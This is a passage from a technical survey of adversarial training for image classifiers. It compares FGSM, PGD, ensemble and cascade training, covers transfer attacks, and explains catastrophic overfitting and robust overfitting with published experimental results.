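| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
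| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random step made the attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 stronger. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the model's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. Against the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps were still more effective. The random step also helped against the ordinary networks, so some misleading curvature exists near images even without adversarial training.

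Adding a random step makes a single-step attack a better test, but training on that attack can still leave a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the random-step attack for 100 epochs. The network classified more than 90% of images correctly under that attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### FGSM and PGD training compared

Mądry and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between training attacks. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks, a simple one and one with layers ten times as wide, separately on clean images, FGSM images and PGD images, with an attack budget of ε = 8.

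| Training images | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Clean | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM networks scored highest under FGSM and lowest under PGD, below even the networks without adversarial training. Extra width did not help them. The wide network's average training loss on FGSM images was 0.0056, not far above the 0.0037 that the same architecture reached when trained on clean images. Training had almost completely solved the single-step problem, but with a degenerate solution.

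PGD training lowered accuracy on clean images, but the trained model still classified nearly half the images correctly under PGD attack. The failed attempt at iterative training on ImageNet therefore did not rule out iterative training, at least on smaller images.

Mądry and colleagues call the FGSM result label leaking, and say that FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that the network can overfit to them. Their attack used the true label, and both FGSM networks were more accurate under attack than on clean images, so label leaking probably contributed. But networks can also reach the degenerate minimum when the training attack never uses the true label, as the ImageNet networks did with the least-likely-class step.

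Tramèr and colleagues also checked this on MNIST, training with FGSM computed from the predicted class to avoid label leaking. They again measured the loss FGSM reached as a fraction of the loss an iterative attack reached.

| MNIST architecture | Ordinary training | FGSM training, predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| A: convolutional | 17% | 0% |
| B: convolutional, with input dropout | 25% | 8% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% |
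| C: convolutional, tanh units | 25% | 0% |
| D: fully connected | 49% | 16% |

The attack became weaker in every case. After training, network C had an error rate of 3.7% under FGSM, 17.1% when a random step came first, and 29.3% on FGSM images computed on network B. Input dropout, which randomly removes some pixels during training, reduced the damage to network B, perhaps because it made the training perturbations more varied. It helped the other architectures little. Network D stayed close to linear, which limited how much misleading curvature it could have.

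Label leaking and degenerate minima also have different symptoms. With label leaking, accuracy under a one-step attack can exceed clean accuracy. Whether or not this happens, a degenerate minimum produces a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and accuracy under a stronger attack with the same perturbation budget.

### Multi-step training and other norms

Training with a stronger attack such as PGD is one way to avoid the degenerate minimum. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, claim that PGD training still suffers from it when the attacker measures perturbations with a different norm. The budget ε limits the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel, while the ℓ₂ norm measures the overall length of the perturbation, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

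Li and colleagues trained an MNIST network with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It was 92.8% accurate under an ℓ₂ version of PGD that allowed perturbations of length up to 4.0. When they replaced the gradient at each step with an average of gradients at randomly shifted copies of the image, accuracy fell to 0.0%. A limit of 4.0 is large, since Mądry and colleagues judged that perturbations of length 4.5 could change which digit an image shows. With a limit of 2.0, accuracy under the new attack was 41%.

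There is good independent evidence of masking in such networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that PGD overestimates the ℓ₂ robustness of their MNIST network, which a gradient-free attack showed to be much more fragile. They suspect the first layer is responsible, because it had learned to threshold pixel values and so the gradient may not reflect the effect of small changes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that MNIST networks trained against several norms at once could also resist gradient-based attacks but be vulnerable to gradient-free ones.

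It is less clear that this is the same degenerate minimum. Li and colleagues blame a loss surface that training has flattened around each image, whereas the ImageNet network's gradients had grown. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) argues that small gradients cannot explain why gradient attacks still seem to work as well as any others in the ℓ∞ norm, and points to thresholding instead. Li and colleagues' results support this objection. Under the ℓ∞ budget used in training, their network was 92.5% accurate against PGD and 91.3% against the new attack, so there was no sign that training had weakened the attack it used.

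Thresholding also suits MNIST unusually well, because more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1. Li and colleagues did not see a similar effect on CIFAR-10. They suggest that its higher-dimensional images make even a degenerate minimum hard to reach with multi-step training.

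## Ensemble adversarial training: taking the attack from other models

A network can reach the degenerate minimum because its own weights determine the attack it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which reduces this influence by taking some of the attacks from other networks that are already trained and have fixed weights. The method still trains a single classifier, and the ensemble only supplies perturbations.

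The cubic loss from the earlier sections, 0.5 + δ − cδ³ with ε = 0.1, shows why this helps. The network's own FGSM step moves the pixel to δ = +0.1, where a larger c lowers the loss. Suppose two other networks both move it to −0.1, where a larger c raises the loss. If training uses the three networks equally often, the average training loss is 0.57 at c = 300 and 0.63 at c = 500, so spoiling the gradient no longer lowers the training loss. This depends on the other networks finding the harmful direction. If they also moved the pixel to +0.1, a larger c would still lower the training loss.

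Tramèr and colleagues also considered training a second network to generate the attacks. They expected this to need careful tuning, since either network could overpower the other and produce a similar degenerate solution.

### The training loop

The method adds one choice to ordinary single-step training:

1. Train one or more source networks on clean images and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, choose at random between the current network and the source networks.
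3. Compute the least-likely-class step on the chosen network for half of the images, and replace those images with the attacked versions.
4. Update the current network's weights on the whole batch, using the true labels.

With two source networks, about a third of the attacked images come from the network in training. With three, the share is a quarter.

The source networks never change, so their perturbations can be computed once for the whole training set. With two source networks, only every third batch would then need a new attack gradient, so the average batch would take less computation than in standard single-step training. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to use batches of 16 images rather than 32. Training Inception v3 took 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the earlier single-step network. They attribute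 the longer training to both the smaller batches and the harder examples.

### A bound borrowed from domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one kind of data and face another. Tramèr and colleagues treat each source network's attacked images as one kind of training data and the images from a future attack as the new kind. For a simplified version of the method that trains only on images attacked with k source networks, they adapt an existing theorem. With probability at least 1 − p, every model h in the class satisfies

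| training loss of h − expected loss of h under the future attack | ≤ D + 2R + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

N is the number of training examples. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels and shrinks toward zero as N grows. D is the discrepancy between the training attacks and the future attack:

D = (1/k) · Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ of | Pᵢ(h₁ and h₂ agree) − P\*(h₁ and h₂ agree) |

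Here Pᵢ is the probability on images attacked with source i, and P\* is the probability on images from the future attack. D is small if every pair of models agrees about equally often on both kinds of image. Roughly, models that resist the training attacks best should also resist the future attack best.

The theorem does not show that D is small, and nobody can measure D for an attack that does not exist yet. Keeping D small is hard when the networks are flexible. If the class contains two networks that agree on the training attacks but disagree on the future one, D is close to 1 and the bound is useless. An attack computed directly on the finished network could easily produce images on which two such networks disagree. Tramèr and colleagues considered stronger guarantees out of reach for ImageNet and relied on experiments instead.

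### Results against transferred attacks

On MNIST, they tested each network on 12 attacks at ε = 0.3, computed with FGSM, iterative FGSM or PGD on freshly trained ordinary networks. The table gives the error rate under the most damaging of the 12.

| Architecture | Own attacks only | One source network | Three source networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: convolutional | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B: convolutional, with input dropout | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
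| C: convolutional, tanh units | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D: fully connected | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

The single source network always had the same architecture as the network in training. This worked well for A and C but made D worse. D's average error over the 12 attacks also rose, from 23.5% to 28.0%, but fell to 15.6% with three source networks. Network B had little masking to correct because input dropout had already limited it.

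For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 with attacks from an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. A second version also used attacks from Inception ResNet v2. They trained Inception ResNet v2 with attacks from ordinary versions of itself and Inception v3. The test attacks came from three networks not used in training: Inception v4 and two other ResNets. They ran five attacks on each of these and on all three together, 20 in total, at ε = 16. The table again gives error rates.

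| Network | Training | Clean | Direct one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Own attacks only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Two source networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Three source networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
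| Inception ResNet v2 | Own attacks only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Two source networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method lowered the error under transferred attacks by about 7 points for both architectures and raised the error on clean images by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third source network to Inception v3's training lowered the error under transferred attacks by only another 0.6 points, but raised it by 13 points under the direct one-step attack, which now made up less of the training. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from the variety of perturbations.

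The most damaging transferred attacks in these tests were all versions of FGSM, because the iterative and random-step attacks of the time transferred poorly. Low error in the last column therefore meant resistance to a fairly weak set of attacks, a limitation that mattered later.

### What direct attacks still found

Ensemble training restored much of the strength of the direct one-step attack. After single-step training of Inception v3, one step reached 7% of the iterative attack's loss. Ensemble training raised this to 13% with two source networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. For Inception ResNet v2, the share rose from 8% to 14%. Two gradient steps also did more damage than a random step followed by a gradient step, so the networks' gradients were again better attack directions than random ones.

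Direct iterative attacks still succeeded about as often against the ensemble-trained network as against the network trained only on its own attacks, which had misclassified nearly every image at ε = 16. The random-step attack was also about as effective against both networks.

The two findings are compatible. A one-step attack that reaches 18% of the maximum is about as good as it was on an ordinary network, but it still falls far short of that maximum. Transferred perturbations are weaker still, since even ordinary networks made fewer errors under them than under their own one-step attacks. Ensemble training therefore removed much of the gradient masking without supplying perturbations close to the inner maximum. A network can learn to resist these weak perturbations while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones.

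Na and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with 110-layer networks. Under iterative FGSM at ε = 4, half the usual budget, accuracy was 9.2% with single-step training and 21.1% with ensemble training. Label leaking was also less severe with ensemble training. At ε = 16, accuracy under one-step FGSM was 72.9%, no longer above the clean accuracy.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 served as a baseline in a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Other teams submitted attacks without access to the defences, and each defence's score was its average accuracy across all the attacks. In the first development round, the network came first among 70 entries with 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 89.9%. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the network was 97.9% accurate without an attack.

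Tramèr and colleagues then released the network so teams could attack it directly, and most of the top entries in the final built on it. The final winner, which also scored 95.3%, removed adversarial noise from images before classifying them. The runner-up resized and padded images at random before passing them to the released network, and scored 92.4%.

Against some attacks, the winner's accuracy fell to 11.8%, far below its average. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly perturbed images and then ran the released network on them. This result is better evidence for ensemble training than the average scores are, though the random perturbation may account for part of the accuracy.

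### Stronger transfer attacks

Resistance to transferred attacks lasts only as long as those attacks remain weak. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, argued that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. A perturbation that fits one ordinary network's gradient closely is then a poor fit for a defended one. Their remedy is to find a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be expensive, so they approximate the result by blurring a single gradient:

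δ = ε · sign(W ∗ g)

W is a small grid of weights, and ∗ denotes convolution, which replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The same blurring works inside iterative attacks. Their best attack fooled eight defences, including the three ensemble-trained ImageNet networks, 82% of the time on average.

Another improvement uses the structure of ResNets. Each block computes z + f(z), where a skip connection passes the input z along unchanged, so the block's derivative is 1 + f′. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces this derivative with 1 + γf′ when computing the attack, with γ below 1, so that a larger share of the gradient comes through the skip connections. The change adds no computation, and in one test at ε = 16 with γ = 0.5, it raised the success rate of PGD images from a 201-layer source network against an ordinary Inception v3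 from 36.0% to 65.5%.

Attackers can also combine source networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Tramèr and colleagues gained nothing by combining their three test networks, but later methods did much better. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate above 98.6% on seven networks for an attack computed on four of them. Even if the attack never failed on those four, it must have averaged at least about 97% on the other three.

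In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a section on these developments to their paper. They report that the attack by Wu and colleagues reduces the accuracy of their best ImageNet network to 22%, compared with 73% under the worst of their own 20 transferred attacks. The theorem's bound did not cover this case, because the new attack was much stronger than the training attacks. They maintain that ensemble training still improves resistance to the newer attacks, but they consider it superseded by multi-step training, which other researchers had by then extended to ImageNet. They describe multi-step training as the best approach whether or not the attacker has access to the weights.

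### Cascade adversarial training

Ensemble training uses ordinary networks as sources of perturbations, but those most harmful to a defended network may come from other defended networks. Na and colleagues tested this with 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks and iterative FGSM at ε = 16. A network trained on one-step attacks classified 55.8% of images correctly when the perturbations came from an ordinary network, and 28.5% when they came from another network trained in the same way.

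Their method, cascade adversarial training, turns this into a source of training images:

1. Train a network on one-step attacks and freeze it.
2. Attack the training images with iterative FGSM on the frozen network, at budgets from 1 to 16 pixel levels.
3. Train a new network on a random mixture of these images and one-step attacks computed on itself, along with clean images.

The new network starts from the same initial weights as the frozen one. Perturbations from deep networks with different starting weights resemble each other less, so they would be less useful for training.

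Na and colleagues combined the method with a penalty on the squared distance between the network's internal responses to a clean image and to its attacked version. The penalty moves only the attacked image's response toward the clean one. The table gives accuracy under direct attacks for 110-layer networks.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 16 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 2 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
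| Own one-step attacks | 92.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% |
| Own one-step attacks, penalty | 92.3% | 91.6% | 64.1% | 20.9% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 21.1% |
| Ensemble, penalty | 91.3% | 54.5% | 66.8% | 38.3% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% |
| Cascade, penalty | 91.5% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 42.5% |

Cascade training did better than ensemble training against iterative attacks, with or without the penalty. At ε = 4, the penalty alone helped about as much as ensemble training alone. But even the best network misclassified more than half the images at this small budget. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, that network resisted only 15 of 100 attacks at ε = 4.

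The results for transferred attacks were more mixed. Na and colleagues computed iterative FGSM examples at ε = 16 on seven other networks, some ordinary and some defended. The lowest accuracies were 54.7% for ensemble training and 56.4% for cascade training. With the penalty, ensemble training did better, at 67.7% compared with 63.9% for cascade training.

The ensemble-trained network was far more vulnerable to perturbations from a second ensemble-trained network (55.8% accuracy) than to perturbations from an ordinary one (77.9%). On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues found no such weakness when they transferred perturbations between two of their ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks. The experiments differ in dataset and architecture, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

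## Catastrophic overfitting: the sudden collapse during training

Ensemble and cascade training used perturbations from other networks. In 2020, Wong and colleagues found a much simpler method that was often enough. They trained one network with FGSM but started each perturbation from random noise. They also found that when FGSM training fails, the network usually becomes moderately robust first, then loses its robustness within an epoch or two.

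### FGSM with a random start

The idea of a random start came from "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times, uses each gradient to update both the weights and the perturbation, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why a perturbation made for other images would be a good starting point, so they guessed that any nonzero start would help. Their training attack is single-step PGD with a random start. It draws each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε, takes one gradient-sign step of size α, and clips the result back to that range.

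The step size α can be larger than ε. Suppose ε is 8 pixel levels, α is 10, and a pixel starts at +3. If the slope is positive, the pixel moves to +13 and clipping returns it to +8. If the slope is negative, it ends at −7.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training with a random step, but they limited both the random step and the gradient step to ε/2. Wong and colleagues compared this method with a version that draws noise from the whole ε budget and takes a full-sized gradient step, running each ten times on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The older version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so some runs probably failed completely while others did well. The newer version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

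In their main experiment, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
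| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A random start raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%, and a slightly larger step added two percentage points. A step of 16/255 returned it to 0%. That step is twice the perturbation budget ε, so clipping sets each pixel's perturbation to exactly +ε or −ε, whatever its random starting value.

Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. This is true when compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test. In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD-7 with the same faster training techniques is 4.6 percentage points ahead of the best FGSM network. The PGD-7 training took over five times as long, partly because it ran for 40 epochs instead of 30.

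Because FGSM training had often produced gradient masking, they also checked small MNIST networks with a solver that computes robustness exactly, without relying on gradients. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least on an easy dataset.

### From robust to defenceless in an epoch

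The networks with 0.00% in the table lost their robustness partway through training, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops suddenly to 0%, even on the training images, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network still does well on its training data.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting more generally, using a weaker attack for training and a stronger one for testing. It occurs when accuracy suddenly rises under the weaker attack and falls under the stronger one, on both training and test images, because the network has overfitted to the weaker attack.

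Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10, which used FGSM without a random start at ε = 8/255. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so a single gradient step was nearly as strong an attack as many steps. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy changed as follows:

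| Test attack | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) repeated the experiment and found nearly the same result. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and three runs with different random seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse. Pan explains that once the training attack stops working, the network is in effect training on clean images.

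Judged by the training log alone, the network appears to be improving. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that accuracy under the training attack may even exceed clean accuracy. This is also the symptom of label leaking.

The end state of a collapse matches the degenerate minimum, and the FGSM networks of Mądry and colleagues look like collapsed networks. But tests on a finished network cannot show whether it was robust earlier in training. The recorded runs show that FGSM training can reach over 40% accuracy under PGD before it moves to a degenerate solution, so it is possible to stop training before the collapse.

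### A cheap check and early stopping

The collapse is so large that a small test can detect it. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked one training batch of 128 images with 5-step PGD. If accuracy dropped suddenly, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop. With 128 images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 4 points, far smaller than a drop from 40% to zero. The attack computes 640 gradients, five per image, which is under 1% of the 100,000 in an epoch of FGSM training.

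With early stopping, the zero-start network's final PGD accuracy rose from 0.00% to 38.86%, and the network with 16/255 steps reached 40.38%. But their clean accuracy was only about 71%, compared with 85% for the random-start network that trained to the end. Early stopping also leaves a gap to PGD training at larger budgets. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 22.2% with a random start and early stopping, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training.

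The attack used for the check must be strong enough to detect the collapse. Pan found that accuracy under 3-step PGD with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the same network, so a check with the 3-step attack would have shown an improvement.

Checking once per epoch can also miss short collapses. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared two 30-epoch runs with random starts, one of which collapsed permanently around epoch 26. The other looked stable from epoch to epoch, but tests every ten batches over the last five epochs showed that it had also suddenly lost its robustness and then regained it within a few batches. A random start may therefore work partly by helping networks recover from collapses, as well as by preventing them.

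### What makes a collapse more likely

The perturbation budget, ε, has the clearest effect on whether training collapses. Two groups trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at a range of budgets and found similar limits. The last two columns show the largest ε at which training did not collapse.

| Experiment | Training length | Zero start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 30 epochs | 6/255 | 9/255 |
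| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 200 epochs | 5/255 | 8/255 |

The random start extends the working range by only three pixel levels in both experiments, so the usual budget of 8/255 is close to the limit. The random-start runs used different step sizes, 1.25ε in the first experiment and ε in the second.

Even at a fixed budget, step size affects whether training collapses. In the 30-epoch runs of Wong and colleagues at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy improved with step size up to 10/255, but steps above 11/255 led to a collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found lower limits in their longer runs. With a random start, training collapsed when the step exceeded 8/255, whether ε was 8/255 or 16/255, which suggests that the absolute size of the step matters more than its ratio to the budget. Without a random start, steps of up to 5/255 did not cause collapse at ε = 8/255. This agrees with the zero-start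 limit in the table, because FGSM from a zero start with a step of 5/255 produces the same perturbations whether the nominal budget is 5/255 or 8/255.

These results also show the effect of the training schedule. Training with a step of 10/255 gave the best FGSM result over 30 epochs but collapsed in a 200-epoch run. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by running random-start training with 25 different seeds. They planned 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold at epochs 50 and 75. Every run collapsed before epoch 70. The 30-epoch schedule raises the learning rate steadily for 12 epochs and lowers it to zero over the next 18.

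They suspect that small learning rates make a collapse more likely, but their experiment changed both the learning rate schedule and the length of training. A collapse does not require a small learning rate, since Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw zero-start training collapse around epoch 13, long before the first reduction in the learning rate. Stopping early is not always a good way to avoid a collapse, because the runs that lasted past epoch 50 had reached higher robust accuracy before they collapsed than the short schedule ever did.

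Network size is a weaker predictor of collapse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* that random-start training may still collapse in larger networks. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse at ε = 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so collapse requires neither depth nor many weights.

Details of the architecture can strongly affect whether a network collapses. Li, Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with zero-start FGSM at ε = 8/255. With the usual first layer, which moves across the image one pixel at a time, the network collapsed. When the layer moved two pixels at a time, the network kept 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Replacing the usual ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at zero, with a smooth alternative gave 47.0%, although clean accuracy was only 74.9%.

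They borrowed both changes from vision transformers, which divide an image into separate patches instead of scanning overlapping regions. Their compact vision transformer did not collapse at ε = 8/255 or even 16/255. Not all vision transformers are immune, since *Blacksmith* (2023) treats catastrophic overfitting as a problem in them and proposes a training method to prevent it.

Near the limit, whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a network with FGSM, random noise and a penalty on changes in the network's output, and training still collapsed for one of three seeds. If a method fails in a third of its runs, three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time, so a few stable runs are weak evidence that a method prevents collapse.

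### Other datasets and attacks

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that single-step and multi-step training performed about equally well on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, up to ε = 4/255, a lower limit than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, zero-start FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs while the zero-start version did not, the reverse of the usual order. They could not repeat the ImageNet runs with many seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

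Extra gradient steps do not always prevent the collapse. In the same experiments, "free" adversarial training and training with 2-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger perturbation budgets than FGSM training.

A collapse can also be slower. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the smallest perturbation needed to change the prediction. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall between epochs 36 and 38 and reached zero only around epoch 65. DeepFool adjusts the size of each perturbation, and after the collapse its perturbations were too small to be effective. FGSM perturbations cannot shrink in this way because their size is fixed.

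Catastrophic overfitting looks even less typical with sparse attacks, which may change a few pixels by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against such attacks and tested them with a strong suite of sparse attacks on up to 20 pixels. Training with a 20-step attack gave 36.2% robust accuracy. Training with a one-step attack gave 0.0%, and a random start did not help.

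The one-step network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly and 90.4% of images perturbed by its own training attack. Shrinking the perturbations exposed few additional errors, and accuracy never fell below 69.1% at any size Zhong and colleagues tried. They conclude that the one-step attack chooses the wrong pixels, whereas in the usual collapse the perturbations are the wrong size. For instance, Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed FGSM network resisted perturbations of 6/255 far better than those of 2/255.

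The sparse case also lacks the sudden change that defines catastrophic overfitting elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues still call it catastrophic overfitting, but they observed large swings in clean accuracy throughout training instead of a jump to near-perfect accuracy under the one-step attack within a few updates. One-step sparse training still reaches a degenerate solution, but checking only for a sudden drop could miss it.

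## Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting compared

Robust accuracy can also decline slowly, even when a network trains against a strong attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this decline robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Late in training, accuracy under PGD keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting both leave the final network less robust than an earlier checkpoint from the same run, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

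### The slow decline under PGD training

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide ResNet, PGD-10 and ε = 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Test error under PGD reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction. It then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. Error on clean test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy did not reveal the loss of robustness.

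The same thing happened on other datasets and with TRADES, a training method that balances clean error against robust error. The table gives test error under PGD.

| Dataset | Training method | ε | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 8/255 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
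| ImageNet | PGD | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of starting from scratch, and its error over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, the decline seems to follow the reduction in the learning rate, even when that reduction is gradual. The best networks from gradual schedules were less robust than the best one from the stepped schedule. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust overfitting began before any reduction. Rice and colleagues suggest that it begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it.

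Larger networks had the same problem. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best error to 41.8% and the final error to 48.8%, which left a gap of 7 points.

Since the best network appears partway through training, a method can look better because its training stopped at the right time. The published TRADES result, 43.4% error, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training at its best point, the same architecture had 42.3% error under the same attack. They conclude that early stopping can match nearly all the recent improvements on PGD training. Their most direct evidence is the comparison with TRADES, where both results used the test set to choose the checkpoint.

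A checkpoint chosen without the test set performs nearly as well as the best one. With an 18-layer ResNet, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the network with the lowest PGD error on them. Its test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the run.

### How the two failures differ

The two differ most clearly in PGD accuracy on the training images, which collapses in catastrophic overfitting but keeps rising in robust overfitting. The table compares Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run with the zero-start FGSM run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed through its collapse.

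| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | An epoch or two | Tens of epochs |
| PGD accuracy, training images | Falls to zero | Rises |
| PGD accuracy, test images | 40.1% to 0.0% | 56.8% to 48.6% |
| Accuracy under the training attack, test images | 43.5% to 86.7% | 56.8% to 48.6% |

The last two rows are identical for robust overfitting because PGD is also the training attack. The network has fitted its training images, and its resistance to PGD carries over less well to new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, the network has fitted the attack instead, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue, so its resistance to FGSM generalises well to new images but not to stronger attacks.

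A simple identity separates the two effects. Let A(attack, images) be the network's accuracy. Then

A(training attack, training images) − A(PGD, test images)
= [A(training attack, training images) − A(PGD, training images)]
+ [A(PGD, training images) − A(PGD, test images)]

The first bracket measures how much the training attack overstates robustness on training images. It is large after a collapse and zero when the training attack is the same PGD attack used for testing. The second bracket is the gap in PGD accuracy between training and test images, which grows in robust overfitting. After a complete collapse, this gap is close to zero because PGD accuracy is near zero on both sets.

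Wong and colleagues monitor training by running PGD on a batch of training images, which detects catastrophic overfitting but cannot detect robust overfitting. Running PGD on held-out images reveals a loss of robustness from either cause, and running it on training images then distinguishes the two.

The network's gradients also behave differently. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The average cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch when their FGSM run collapsed, but declined only gradually in PGD-10 training. Their runs lasted 30 epochs, so this comparison does not cover the long period in which Rice and colleagues observed robust overfitting.

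*Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) found that a collapse also comes with a sudden increase in average gradient size and a sharp drop in accuracy on clean training images. In Pan's run, accuracy on clean held-out images rose instead, so clean accuracy is not a reliable sign of a collapse.

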